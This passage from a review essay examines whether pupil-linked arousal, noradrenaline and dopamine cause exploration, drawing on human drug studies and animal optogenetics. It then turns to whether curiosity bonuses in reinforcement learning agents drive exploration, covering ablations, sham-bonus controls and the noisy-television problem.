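Barkay and colleagues found neither effect when people chose the lower-paying machine, and they concluded that pupil size reflects the value of control only during exploitation. This conclusion has the same weakness as the claim that magnetic stimulation affects only directed exploration. The slope relating pupil size to the payoff difference was −1.58 for exploitative choices (standard error 0.68) and 0.56 for exploratory ones (standard error 0.93). If the errors are independent, the slopes differ by 2.14 with a standard error of about 1.15, which gives p ≈ 0.06.

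### Why timing does not establish cause

Shourkeshti and colleagues conclude that their results support a model in which processes linked to the pupil drive exploration. The timing rules out the possibility that exploring made the pupils grow, but a common cause could still have affected the pupil first and behaviour later.

Growing uncertainty could plausibly cause both the arousal and the exploration. The longer a monkey stays with one target, the less it knows about the other two, whose payoffs keep drifting. This uncertainty could gradually raise arousal and eventually lead the monkey to try another target, even if the arousal contributed nothing to the switch. The matched runs do not fully rule this out, because they had the same rewards over at least six trials, but one monkey might have been exploiting for seven trials and the other for thirty.

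Alternatively, the monkey may begin deciding to explore several trials before it acts. The monkeys responded more slowly as exploration approached, possibly because they were hesitating between staying and leaving. Hesitation could enlarge the pupil. Barkay and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kozunova and colleagues in which people's pupils widened when they deliberately chose an option they had learned was worse. Kozunova and colleagues attributed this to the conflict of overriding a strong preference.

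Shourkeshti and colleagues also recorded neurons in the frontal eye field, a prefrontal region involved in eye movements. When pupils were larger, activity there was less consistent across trials with the same choice. In a mediation analysis, this inconsistency statistically accounted for part of the link between pupil size and the start of exploration. Such an analysis compares regressions with and without the intermediate variable, so it still relies on correlations. If uncertainty affects the pupil, the neurons and the choice, the analysis can find mediation where there is no causal chain.

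### The pupil as a proxy

Even an experiment that changed pupil size would not show which brain system had changed. Weiss, Liu and Wang (2025), in *The Contribution of the Locus Ceruleus–Norepinephrine System*, cite evidence that stimulating the locus coeruleus widens the pupil. They also cite evidence that pupil size rises and falls with acetylcholine, another chemical involved in arousal, and changes when researchers activate the dorsal raphe nucleus, which releases serotonin.

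Drug studies show that pupil size can be only loosely linked to noradrenaline. In *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022) gave some people propranolol, which blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors, and others amisulpride, which blocks some dopamine receptors. Pupils shrank more after amisulpride than after a placebo (p = 0.003), whereas earlier studies had found no effect of propranolol on pupil size. A researcher who used pupil size to check whether propranolol had reached the brain could therefore wrongly conclude that it had not.

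### Drugs that act on noradrenaline

Warren and colleagues tested the theory's prediction with atomoxetine, a treatment for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder that slows the removal of noradrenaline and so raises its level between cells. In two sessions a week apart, 22 people took 40 mg of atomoxetine in one and a placebo in the other, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. About three hours after each dose, they played the Horizon Task, with one, six or eleven free choices per game.

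The researchers expected atomoxetine to increase random exploration, but the drug reduced it. Decision noise increased less with the horizon on atomoxetine than on placebo (p < 0.01). The drug had no significant effect on the information bonus, which measures directed exploration (p = 0.60), or on how much the bonus increased with the horizon (p = 0.78).

The effect was uneven in the fitted group averages. In games where people had seen one machine more often than the other, going from one free choice to six raised decision noise by 4.6 points on placebo and 1.4 on atomoxetine. In games where they had seen both machines equally often, the same change raised it by 2.2 points on placebo and 2.8 on atomoxetine, a small difference in the opposite direction. Games with equal information and six choices are the standard test of random exploration in this task, so the finding depends on the other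 conditions. Part of it also comes from higher noise under atomoxetine when only one choice remained (p = 0.07), which makes the increase from one choice to six smaller.

Warren and colleagues offer three explanations. Noradrenaline may reduce decision noise, contrary to the theory. Or participants may have been tired after hours of other experiments, so their noradrenaline was low and the drug raised it to a moderate level. Or atomoxetine may have strengthened the brief bursts of noradrenaline more than the steady level. The researchers found no sign of the slower, more variable responses that high steady levels should produce. In an earlier study, Jepma and colleagues tested reboxetine, which also slows the removal of noradrenaline, and found no effect on exploration. But that study compared separate groups of people, which makes a drug effect harder to detect, and its gambling task could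 not distinguish the two kinds of exploration.

Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, reduced noradrenaline's effects instead. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, which received 40 mg of propranolol, 400 mg of amisulpride or a placebo. They excluded one person in the amisulpride group who did not engage with the task. Participants saw up to three sample apples from each of three trees, then had either one or six picks from the trees.

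The team studied a crude form of random exploration that ignores everything the person has learned. On a fraction ε of choices, the person picks any tree with equal probability, so each of the three trees gets ε/3 of all choices this way, even if it is clearly bad. More careful strategies rarely choose a tree whose only sample was poor, so how often people choose that tree reflects ε. The propranolol group chose it less often than the placebo group (p = 0.005) and had a lower fitted ε (p = 0.002). People in the propranolol group were also more likely to repeat their earlier choice when the same set of trees appeared again (p = 0.001). Amisulpride had no clear effect on any of these measures.

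These three measures agree, but they may not all concern exploration. If propranolol reduced random exploration in the Horizon Task's sense, its effect should have been larger when people had six picks than when they had one. But neither its effect on ε (p = 0.28) nor its effect on choices of the poor tree (p = 0.13) differed significantly between the two conditions. The drug may therefore have made people less careless in general. Dubois and colleagues argue against this, noting that people chose the poor tree more often when they had six picks and did not make those choices any faster than others. This is evidence that some of the choices were exploratory, but it does not establish that propranolol reduced those in particular.

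Cremer and colleagues used the same two drugs at the same doses but interpreted their results in the opposite way. Their 69 participants harvested apples from a tree whose yield fell with each harvest, and decided when to spend 6 or 12 seconds travelling to a new one. The researchers counted every departure as exploration. People generally stayed when the last harvest had been good. This tendency was about 12% weaker in the propranolol group than in the placebo group, and the researchers inferred that blocking noradrenaline made choices noisier.

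That conclusion rests on a single interaction (p = 0.050). When the team fitted a learning model to the choices, its noise parameter was almost identical in the propranolol and placebo groups (p = 0.98). The three groups also left trees equally often (p = 0.62). This evidence is too weak to contradict Dubois and colleagues' result. Amisulpride had a clearer effect, making people's choices depend more on the last harvest and on travel time (both p < 0.001).

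*Dual contributions of noradrenaline to behavioural flexibility and motivation* (2018), a study of three monkeys, fits better with the results from Dubois and colleagues. Researchers injected the monkeys with clonidine at doses known to reduce activity in the locus coeruleus. The monkeys chose between repeating a sequence of actions and switching to another. Higher doses made their choices more consistent without changing how often they switched.

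### Drugs that act on dopamine

Dopamine is best known for its role in learning from rewards, but researchers have also linked it to directed exploration. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020) tested 31 men in three sessions a week apart. In each session, the men took 150 mg of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine; 2 mg of haloperidol, which blocks a type of dopamine receptor; or a placebo. They then made 300 choices between four slot machines with drifting payoffs while in a brain scanner.

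The researchers labelled a choice exploitative if the man picked the machine with the highest rating in their model. They labelled any other choice directed exploration if he picked the most uncertain machine, and random exploration if he did not. L-dopa reduced directed exploration by 2.82 percentage points compared with placebo (p < 0.001) and left random exploration unchanged. Haloperidol had no effect on either. The researchers had expected L-dopa to increase both kinds of exploration and haloperidol to reduce both.

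L-dopa did not change the men's winnings, reaction times or how often they switched machines, so it did not impair them generally. The fitted information bonus fell too. The model used to estimate it accounts for perseveration, the habit of repeating the last choice whatever its value, which could otherwise look like a dislike of uncertain options. But this task also had the reward-information confound, so separating directed from random exploration depends more on the model than it would in the Horizon Task.

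The scans did not show how L-dopa had this effect. Neither drug changed the difference in brain activity between exploring and exploiting. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, followed total uncertainty less closely under L-dopa. They suggest that L-dopa delayed the point at which growing uncertainty prompts people to explore, but this idea needs to be tested in a new experiment.

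| Study | Drug and main action | People | Task | Effect compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Atomoxetine, 40 mg: raises noradrenaline | 22, each tested on drug and placebo | Horizon Task | Less random exploration, directed unchanged |
| Dubois and colleagues | Propranolol, 40 mg: blocks some noradrenaline receptors | 59 in three groups | Three trees, one or six picks | Less value-free random choice |
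| Dubois and colleagues | Amisulpride, 400 mg: blocks some dopamine receptors | Same study | Same task | No clear change |
| Cremer and colleagues | Propranolol, 40 mg | 69 in three groups | Leaving depleting trees | Choices depended slightly less on the last harvest (p = 0.050) |
| Cremer and colleagues | Amisulpride, 400 mg | Same study | Same task | Choices depended more on the last harvest and travel time |
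| Chakroun and colleagues | L-dopa, 150 mg: raises dopamine | 31 men, each tested on both drugs and placebo | Four slot machines with drifting payoffs | Directed exploration down 2.82 points, random unchanged |
| Chakroun and colleagues | Haloperidol, 2 mg: blocks some dopamine receptors | Same study | Same task | No clear change |

### Why the drug results conflict

Atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, and propranolol, which blocks some of its effects, both seemed to make choices less random, and these results are the hardest to reconcile. The U-shaped relationship offers one explanation, because drugs with opposite actions can have the same effect on people who start on opposite sides of the curve. Suppose that decision noise equals 4 + (L − 5)², where L is a person's noradrenaline level on an arbitrary scale. A tired person at level 3 and an alert person at level 7 both have a noise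 of 8. A drug that raises the tired person's level to 5 cuts the noise to 4, and so does a drug that lowers the alert person's level to 5.

This explanation can fit almost any result, so it is testable only if researchers measure each person's noradrenaline level before giving the drug and predict the direction of the change. None of these studies measured noradrenaline in the brain. Chakroun and colleagues roughly estimated each man's starting dopamine level from his blink rate and working memory, but neither measure predicted how the drugs affected him.

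Dose can also reverse a drug's effect. Haloperidol blocks receptors on the cells that receive dopamine, but at low doses it may mainly block receptors on the cells that release it. Those receptors normally limit its release, so blocking them can increase dopamine. Chakroun and colleagues suspect that 2 mg had some of both effects, which would explain why they found no overall change. Dose cannot explain the disagreement over propranolol, because both teams gave 40 mg.

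The drugs also have more than one target. Atomoxetine raises dopamine as well as noradrenaline in the prefrontal cortex. Propranolol slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, which people might notice. Cremer and colleagues found no correlation above 0.13 between such bodily changes and how often people left a tree. Where a drug acts may also matter. L-dopa probably raises dopamine mostly in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain important for learning from rewards, and less in the prefrontal cortex. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which a drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex increased directed exploration. If both results hold, the effect of dopamine on directed exploration depends on where in the brain dopamine rises.

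The studies define exploration differently. Warren and colleagues define random exploration as the increase in decision noise when more choices remain. For Dubois and colleagues, it is choosing without regard to anything learned. Cremer and colleagues counted leaving a tree as exploration, but the best way to collect apples is to leave once the yield falls below the orchard's average, so a person who leaves then may be exploiting a good rule. A drug could therefore affect one of these measures and not the others without the results contradicting each other.

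Researchers could settle some of this by giving the same people several doses of one drug and having them do more than one task in each session. Current evidence suggests that drugs acting on noradrenaline can change how variable people's choices are, and that L-dopa can reduce directed exploration, but nobody can yet reliably predict the direction of such effects.

### Direct control of the locus coeruleus

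In animals, researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the activity of chosen cells. They give the cells a gene for a protein that responds to light (optogenetics) or to an otherwise inactive drug (chemogenetics), and can then excite or silence only those cells.

Warren and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Tervo and colleagues manipulated the release of noradrenaline in the anterior cingulate cortex of rodents. The rodents played a game against computer opponents that tried to predict each animal's next choice from its past ones. The animals found winning patterns of choices and kept using them against weak opponents, but strong opponents could exploit any pattern, so the animals switched to choosing at random. Increasing noradrenaline release made the animals more likely to switch to random choice, and suppressing it made them less likely to.

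This is stronger evidence of cause than any of the drug studies, because the researchers both raised and lowered one chemical, noradrenaline, in one brain region. Raising it made choices more random, which bears on sufficiency, and suppressing it made them less random, which bears on necessity. The implications for exploration are less certain, because random choice is the best way to beat an opponent that predicts your moves, even if you learn nothing from it. The experiment is therefore evidence about variability in choice, which random exploration depends on, but not about whether animals vary their choices to gain information.

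Kabanova, Fedorov and Eschenko (2024), in *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, found that the effect of reducing noradrenaline can depend on how much of the brain is affected. They trained rats to find food in a maze and then moved the food without warning. Rats with less noradrenaline in the anterior cingulate cortex kept entering empty arms for longer than other rats, as Tervo and colleagues' results would predict. But when the researchers suppressed noradrenaline throughout the brain, the rats persisted less. Neither reduction affected how quickly the rats learned.

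This matters for the human studies because a pill reaches the whole brain. Suppose that noradrenaline in one region makes an animal more likely to abandon an old choice, while noradrenaline elsewhere makes it more likely to persist. A drug would then combine the two effects, and could increase switching, reduce it or barely change it. Small differences in dose or task might reverse the direction of the effect.

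### Does induced arousal match natural arousal?

All these interventions produce or remove arousal artificially, which may have different effects from arousal that rises or falls on its own. Hebisch, Ghassemieh and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Task-irrelevant stimuli reliably boost phasic pupil-linked arousal*, which reports three experiments with 95 people. In two of them, participants judged whether a faint striped pattern was present in flickering visual noise, and they tended to answer "absent" too often. This bias was smaller on trials where their pupils happened to widen more during the decision, as earlier studies had found.

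The team then played bursts of white noise that had nothing to do with the task. The sounds widened the pupil in almost everyone, but did not reduce the bias in either experiment (p = 0.15 and 0.28). They also had no detectable effect on bias in a third experiment, in which people judged the average angle of eight patterns (p = 0.82).

This experiment tested perceptual decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about exploration. Each trial had a correct answer, and participants gained nothing by trying the less familiar response. A bias towards answering "absent" is also different from a preference for a known reward. The experiment is still relevant because a reliable correlation between pupil size and behaviour did not hold when the researchers widened the pupil themselves.

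Hebisch and colleagues consider two interpretations. If the sounds produced the same brain state as the task did, then arousal does not cause the smaller bias, and the two may both result from something else, such as deciding against one's usual answer. If the sounds produced a different state, the experiment provides little evidence about the state the task produces. The locus coeruleus responds to sounds, but so does the inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the brainstem that can also widen the pupil.

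The sounds may also have been too weak. The brief sounds in the second experiment widened the pupil by about 3%, while natural responses averaged from −19% in the lowest eighth of trials to +20% in the highest. If bias falls steadily as the pupil response grows, a 3% dilation should change bias by less than a tenth of the difference between those extremes. Hebisch and colleagues think the sounds' weakness is unlikely to explain the complete absence of an effect, but an effect that small would be hard to detect. Their statistical evidence for no effect ranged from moderate to very slight, depending on when the sound played.

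Weiss and colleagues compared induced and natural arousal by measuring brain activity in 11 mice. The mice were awake with their heads held still, and had no task. Every 30 seconds, the researchers used light to stimulate the locus coeruleus for two seconds, which widened the pupil. In other sessions, they selected natural dilations of about the same size. Neither the starting size of the pupil nor the amount of widening differed significantly between the two sets.

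The electrical activity of the cortex did differ between natural and stimulated pupil dilation. During natural dilation, only fast rhythms, above 30 cycles per second, changed significantly, and they became stronger. During stimulated dilation, fast rhythms also became stronger, but several slower ones weakened. A classifier trained only on the strength of the fastest rhythms identified the kind of dilation correctly 88% of the time. Natural arousal probably involves several chemical systems acting together, while the light stimulation activated the locus coeruleus directly and other systems only through it.

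Two states can therefore produce the same pupil size but different cortical activity. If stimulating the locus coeruleus made an animal explore, it would show that this artificial state can cause exploration, but the natural state might lack whatever feature was responsible. To match the natural state more closely, researchers would need to record several signals at once, such as noradrenaline, cortical rhythms and pupil size, when animals begin exploring on their own, and then adjust the stimulation until it reproduces all of them. Researchers who steer a neural network face a similar problem when they push its activations outside their normal range.

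Silencing cells avoids part of the difficulty because it removes natural activity rather than imitating it. In the monkeys' three-target task, for example, researchers could briefly silence the locus coeruleus after a missed reward, while the pupil is widening, which is when exploration tends to begin. As a sham control, they could deliver the same light to animals whose cells do not respond to it. If natural arousal helps to start exploration, silencing should make the monkeys stay with their current target more often after the same run of rewards, without making their eye movements slower or less accurate.

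## Curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning agents

Researchers can delete one signal from a computer program and leave everything else unchanged, whereas a drug or a pulse of light changes many things in a brain at once. They have often deleted the curiosity bonus, an extra reward that an agent computes when it meets something it predicts badly. These experiments show that the bonus can change what an agent learns, but they provide much less evidence about what makes the agent explore after it has finished learning.

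In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into its next action. This works badly when rewards are rare. An agent that must cross several rooms to earn anything may never get there by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. A bonus supplies rewards along the way. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the general formula for the total reward at each step:

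r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

Here rᵉ is the extrinsic reward from the task, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward the agent computes, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts.

### How a program computes the bonus

The simplest bonus would be the agent's error in predicting the next image. However, an agent watching leaves move in the wind would then keep earning rewards, because it could never predict every pixel. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, predicted features of the image instead. An encoder network φ turns each image s into a list of numbers. An inverse model learns to work out, from the features of two successive images, which action the agent took between them. This trains the encoder to keep what the agent can affect, and gives it no reason to keep the leaves. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones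 and the action. Writing φ̂ for that prediction, the bonus is

rⁱ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(next s) − φ(next s)‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences, and η sets the scale. Here is one update with invented numbers and only two features instead of the real encoder's 288.

1. The policy receives the current image and chooses to move forward.
2. The game returns the next image and a task reward of zero.
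3. The forward model has predicted features of (0.2, 0.5), and the encoder computes actual features of (0.6, 0.2).
4. The squared differences are 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.25. With η = 1, the bonus is 0.125, and this is also the total reward.
5. The training algorithm makes moving forward from similar images more likely if the total reward was higher than expected.
6. The algorithm also adjusts the forward model to predict these features better, and the encoder and inverse model to identify the action better.

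If the forward model's error on each feature has halved by the agent's next visit, the bonus falls to a quarter of its old value, about 0.03. The bonus therefore fades as a place becomes familiar, and the agent can earn more elsewhere.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the need to predict what happens next. Their method uses a target network f, whose random weights never change, and a predictor network f̂, which learns to copy the target's output on the images the agent has seen. The bonus for an image is

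rⁱ = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The predictor copies the target's output well on images like those it has trained on and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. The target always gives the same output for the same image, so chance events in the game do not make its output unpredictable.

### Training with and without the bonus

The usual test is to train one set of agents with the bonus and another without it. Pathak and colleagues did this in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the agent's only reward was one point for finding a vest. When agents started at least 270 steps from the vest, those trained with the bonus learned to reach it every time, while those trained without it never did. From 350 steps away, the agents without the bonus failed again, but two-thirds of the training runs with it succeeded. That fraction is a rough estimate because the team trained each kind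 of agent only three times.

Burda and colleagues compared three kinds of agent on six Atari games with rare rewards. One had no bonus, one had the distillation bonus, and one had a bonus for errors in predicting features of the next image. The table gives their average final scores.

| Game | No bonus | Next-image bonus | Distillation bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
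| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The distillation bonus raised scores greatly in three games and made little difference in the others. Other changes may explain part of the difference from agents with no bonus, because the agents with a bonus also estimated future bonuses separately from future task rewards and counted bonuses they could earn after a "game over". The two bonuses are easier to compare because the agents using them differed only in what the predictor had to predict.

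These training-time tests show that the bonus changed what the agents learned, and that in some games this training algorithm needed the bonus to make progress.

### Does the bonus drive the finished agent?

In both methods, the policy chooses actions from images and never receives the bonus as an input. The bonus affects the policy only by changing its weights during training. Once the weights are fixed, forcing the bonus up or down cannot change the agent's actions, so P(explore | do(bonus high)) equals P(explore | do(bonus low)). A researcher who kept computing the bonus might still find that it rose whenever the agent explored, because new surroundings would increase both the bonus and exploration.

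*Remember to be Curious* (2026) describes an agent that explores 3D scans of real buildings. The model that computes its curiosity bonus runs only during training. Afterwards, the agent chooses its movements from camera images alone.

Pathak and colleagues showed that an agent can keep exploring without the bonus after training. They trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward, then ran the resulting policy on other levels without further training. It covered an average distance of 319 on Level 3, compared with 711 on the level where it had trained. On Level 2, which is set at night and looks very different, it covered only 32. A second agent, trained from scratch on Level 3 with the bonus for as long as the first had trained on Level 1, covered only 12.

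A bonus can still steer an agent that keeps learning, because each update changes where the agent goes next. When Pathak and colleagues kept training the Level 1 agent on Level 3 with the bonus, its average distance fell from 319 to 98. They explain that the agent could not get past a difficult point and already predicted everything before it well, so it had almost no bonus left to earn and its policy slowly deteriorated.

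To find out whether a curiosity signal drives a trained agent, a researcher needs a run-time test, and the first step is to fix the agent's weights. If a design gives the policy its latest bonus as an input, the researcher can then change that input directly. The table shows three possible results for hypothetical agents, measured by rooms visited.

| | Trained with bonus, input normal | Same agent, input replaced | New agent trained without bonus | Interpretation |
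|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 | 12 | 4 | The bonus shaped learning, but the finished agent does not use it |
| Agent B | 12 | 5 | 4 | The bonus shaped learning, and the finished agent uses it |
| Agent C | 12 | 5 | 12 | The finished agent uses the bonus, but an agent can learn to explore without it |

Comparing training with and without the bonus cannot distinguish agent A from agent B, and it would make agent C's bonus look irrelevant. For the replacement, a researcher could use bonus values recorded in another episode. These values have a normal range but are unrelated to what the agent is seeing, whereas a constant zero might disrupt the policy simply because that input never appeared in training.

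If the policy doesn't receive the bonus, it may still have developed an internal measure of novelty. The building explorer could do this by comparing its current view with earlier ones. A researcher could look for a direction in the policy's activations that tracks the bonus, then steer the trained agent up and down along it. If that direction drives exploration, steering up should make the agent leave familiar rooms sooner, and steering down should make it stay longer. Steering by the same amount along a random direction should have neither effect, and collisions with walls should not increase.

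### Separating the bonus from the training algorithm

Even showing that a bonus improved learning requires keeping everything else the same. By 2019, many papers had introduced a new bonus together with a newer training algorithm, a different network or a longer training period, and compared the combination with older results. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) held these constant in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They gave several bonuses to the same agent, Rainbow, and trained every version on 200 million frames of each game.

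When tested with the same agent, the newer bonuses did not significantly outperform the older ones on *Montezuma's Revenge*. An older bonus, based on estimates of how often the agent had seen similar images, matched the newer ones at about 5,000 points. All of them beat a simple agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions, which eventually made up 1% of its choices. But on five of the six hard games, the simple agent did about as well as those with bonuses. On most of the easier games, the older bonus lowered scores, while the distillation and prediction-error bonuses matched the simple agent.

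The older bonus also scored about 5,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 3,700 when its inventors introduced it. Ali Taïga and colleagues attribute such gains mostly to Rainbow, a stronger agent than earlier researchers had used. Researchers who combined a new bonus with a stronger agent could therefore credit the bonus with an improvement that the old bonus would also have shown with that agent. To separate the effects of the agent and the bonus, researchers need to test both the old and new agents with both bonuses.

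The benchmark suggests that the distillation formula alone did not produce the whole improvement that Burda and colleagues reported. It does not contradict their result, because Ali Taïga and colleagues used only the formula, without the separate treatment of bonuses and task rewards, and most of Burda and colleagues' experiments ran for nearly 2 billion frames.

Extra training can mislead in the same way. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) tested novelty bonuses while training a small language model to solve maths problems. The model's average score over five benchmarks was 45.6% without a bonus and 48.9% with a method that used a distillation bonus. But training for four times as many steps without a bonus gave 47.3%, about half of the improvement. A bonus based on distance from recent correct answers gave 47.4%, almost the same as longer training. Adding a novelty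 bonus directly to the task reward made results worse, so the effect also depends on how the bonus is used in training.

### Sham bonuses

An experiment that compares a curiosity bonus only with no bonus lacks a placebo control. The bonus gives the agent information about which states are novel, but it also makes rewards larger and more variable, and either change could alter what the agent learns. Three sham bonuses would separate these effects. In the example below, an agent takes four steps and earns an average bonus of 0.3.

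| Step | Real bonus | Shuffled | Constant | Delayed by one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| New room | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Familiar room | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Half-known stairs | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Shuffling the bonus keeps the same values but assigns them to the wrong states. If agents explore just as well with a shuffled bonus, the original bonus did not help them by providing information about novelty.

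Giving an agent the same bonus at every step tests whether a steady reward is enough to produce behavior attributed to curiosity. Prediction error is never negative, so in a game that ends when the player dies, a curiosity bonus also rewards staying alive. The Mario agent learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so. Pathak and colleagues suggest it learned this because dying early would have kept it from seeing new parts of the game, but a constant bonus might have taught it the same behavior.

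A delayed bonus keeps the values in the same order but delivers them too late for the training algorithm to connect them with the actions that produced them. The delay has to be long because many algorithms multiply future rewards by 0.99 for each step. At that rate, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value, while one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

No one seems to have published a study of agents trained on a shuffled, constant or delayed curiosity bonus. The closest experiments use random rewards. In the Doom maze, Pathak and colleagues replaced the curiosity bonus with noise from three kinds of distribution, over a range of settings. None of these agents reached the vest from 270 steps away, which is good evidence that the content of the bonus mattered in that maze.

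Noise does surprisingly well in other tasks. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) added random numbers with an average of zero to the task reward and reduced their size as training went on. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to turn a block and earned a reward only when the block reached the target position. A standard algorithm scored 0 on its own, 60 with the noise and 70 with a distillation bonus. Comparing that bonus only with no bonus would have made novelty appear responsible for all 70 points. Ma and colleagues did not match the noise to the size of the distillation bonus, so this is only a rough control. They acknowledge that noise works poorly when rewards are extremely rare or tasks are very long, which fits the failure in the Doom maze.

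Aenugu (2020), in *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning*, gave agents small random bonuses on about half of all steps and argued that such disturbances explain part of the benefit of curiosity. Agents with random bonuses beat agents with no bonus in 23 of 47 Atari games using one algorithm and in 16 of 33 using another. Both fractions are just under half, as we would expect if random bonuses made no difference overall, although a few games showed large gains. Aenugu did not compare random bonuses with real novelty bonuses and describes this as a major limitation.

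A sham bonus, meaning an extra reward unrelated to novelty, would also help to interpret *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026). This study retrained a language-model agent on a simulated chemistry task with its bonus halved, doubled, replaced by a distillation bonus or removed. All the versions with a bonus reached similar final performance, and the version without one levelled off lower. Since the bonus's size and formula made little difference, a sham bonus might have worked too.

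### The noisy-television problem

A curiosity reward can strongly affect behaviour without producing exploration. In the standard example, an agent rewarded for prediction errors can earn rewards forever by watching static on a television, because the next image is always unpredictable, yet it learns nothing. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes a demonstration in which an agent in a maze kept watching a television that played random channels.

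The same trap appeared in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which contains no television. In these experiments, the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action instead of carrying out the new one, so near the boundary between two rooms the agent could not predict which room it would be in next. Burda and colleagues found that the agent with the next-image bonus moved back and forth across such a boundary, which explains why it scored 400 while the agent with no bonus scored 2,497. A researcher who measured exploration by time spent in high-bonus places would have concluded that the bonus was working well.

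Better formulas reduce the problem but don't remove it. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of each image with static, their agent still reached the vest every time, because it could not affect the static and its features could leave the static out. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) made the trap harder to avoid by letting the agent turn on a television anywhere in a maze. The distillation bonus did poorly, even though its target is predictable, because every image of static is new and the predictor needs many examples before its error falls. An agent with no bonus scored about 0.85 out of 1. Only one bonus led to a higher score, about 0.9. It used a memory of past prediction errors and rewarded only unfamiliar kinds of error.

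*Beyond Noisy-TVs* develops another remedy, rewarding the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. Static never becomes more predictable, so watching it should earn no reward.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that the trap does not depend on poor learning. They imagined a machine whose alarm may ring once, at a time the agent can't predict, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display that shows random colours. Playing keeps the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring.

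Suppose the reward is surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to what it saw. The agent receives two bits on average for the first observation, whichever option it picks. After that, it receives one bit every time the active display shows a colour, because the two colours are equally likely, and nothing from the dark display. Even an agent with perfect forecasts therefore receives more reward by playing, however much weight it gives to future rewards.

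Viteri and colleagues define exploration by asking whether one agent's record could replace another's. An agent that inspected can simulate the display because it knows the odds of each colour. But an agent that played cannot reconstruct the answer about the alarm, because the alarm may still ring later however long the machine has been silent. Inspection is therefore better exploration, yet an agent that maximises surprise will not choose it. They proved a similar result for a bonus based on how rarely the agent has seen each observation.

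### Memory and persistent worlds

An agent can also earn repeated bonuses for the same room if the model that computes the bonus forgets the room and predicts it badly when the agent returns. *Remember to be Curious* addresses this with a 3D reconstruction of each building, made from what the agent has seen so far. Before each new image arrives, the reconstruction generates the expected view, and the agent earns a reward if the real view differs enough.

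The researchers trained the agent on 800 buildings and tested it in 100 others. After 1,024 steps, it had seen 74.9% of the reachable surfaces, compared with 68.9% for the best earlier method that also used only colour images. A version of that method with a depth sensor reached 74.6%.

They then retrained the agent with different memories. With a bonus like Pathak and colleagues', which keeps no lasting record of the building, agents spun in place or got stuck against walls. That comparison changes more than memory, because the reconstruction also uses depth images and camera positions during training. A more precise test kept those extra inputs but limited the reconstruction to the last 64 images, and agents then wandered only locally. Shortening the policy's own memory also reduced exploration. The average distance from a point on the building's surface to the nearest point the agent had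 seen was 0.14 metres for the full agent and 1.10 metres for the worst variant.

One result shows that a component used only in training can affect how the finished agent explores. During training, a network called the critic estimates future rewards, but it does not choose actions, so the finished agent can run without it. Agents whose policy received only the current image explored better when the critic had a memory than when it did not. The critic's memory must have worked by changing the policy's weights, just as the bonus does. If the policy has its own memory, the finished agent still uses it, so researchers could test that memory at run time by hiding earlier images from a trained agent.

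*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) argues that bonuses and memory need to be studied together. When an agent sees only part of its surroundings, whether a place is new depends on the agent's history, not just on the current image. A bonus may therefore fail because the agent cannot remember where it has been, and researchers who test only one type of memory could wrongly blame the bonus.

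### Score and coverage

Most of these studies measure success by the task score, which depends on both exploration and exploitation. A better training algorithm can raise the score by helping the agent exploit rewards it has already found. Coverage, such as the number of rooms an agent enters or the share of a building it sees, measures exploration more directly.

An agent can explore more without scoring higher. Burda and colleagues compared agents that counted expected bonuses only up to "game over" with agents that also counted bonuses in later games. The second group found more rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* but had similar average scores, so comparing scores alone would have missed the difference in exploration. Agents trained only on the distillation bonus, with no access to the score, found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one found 21.

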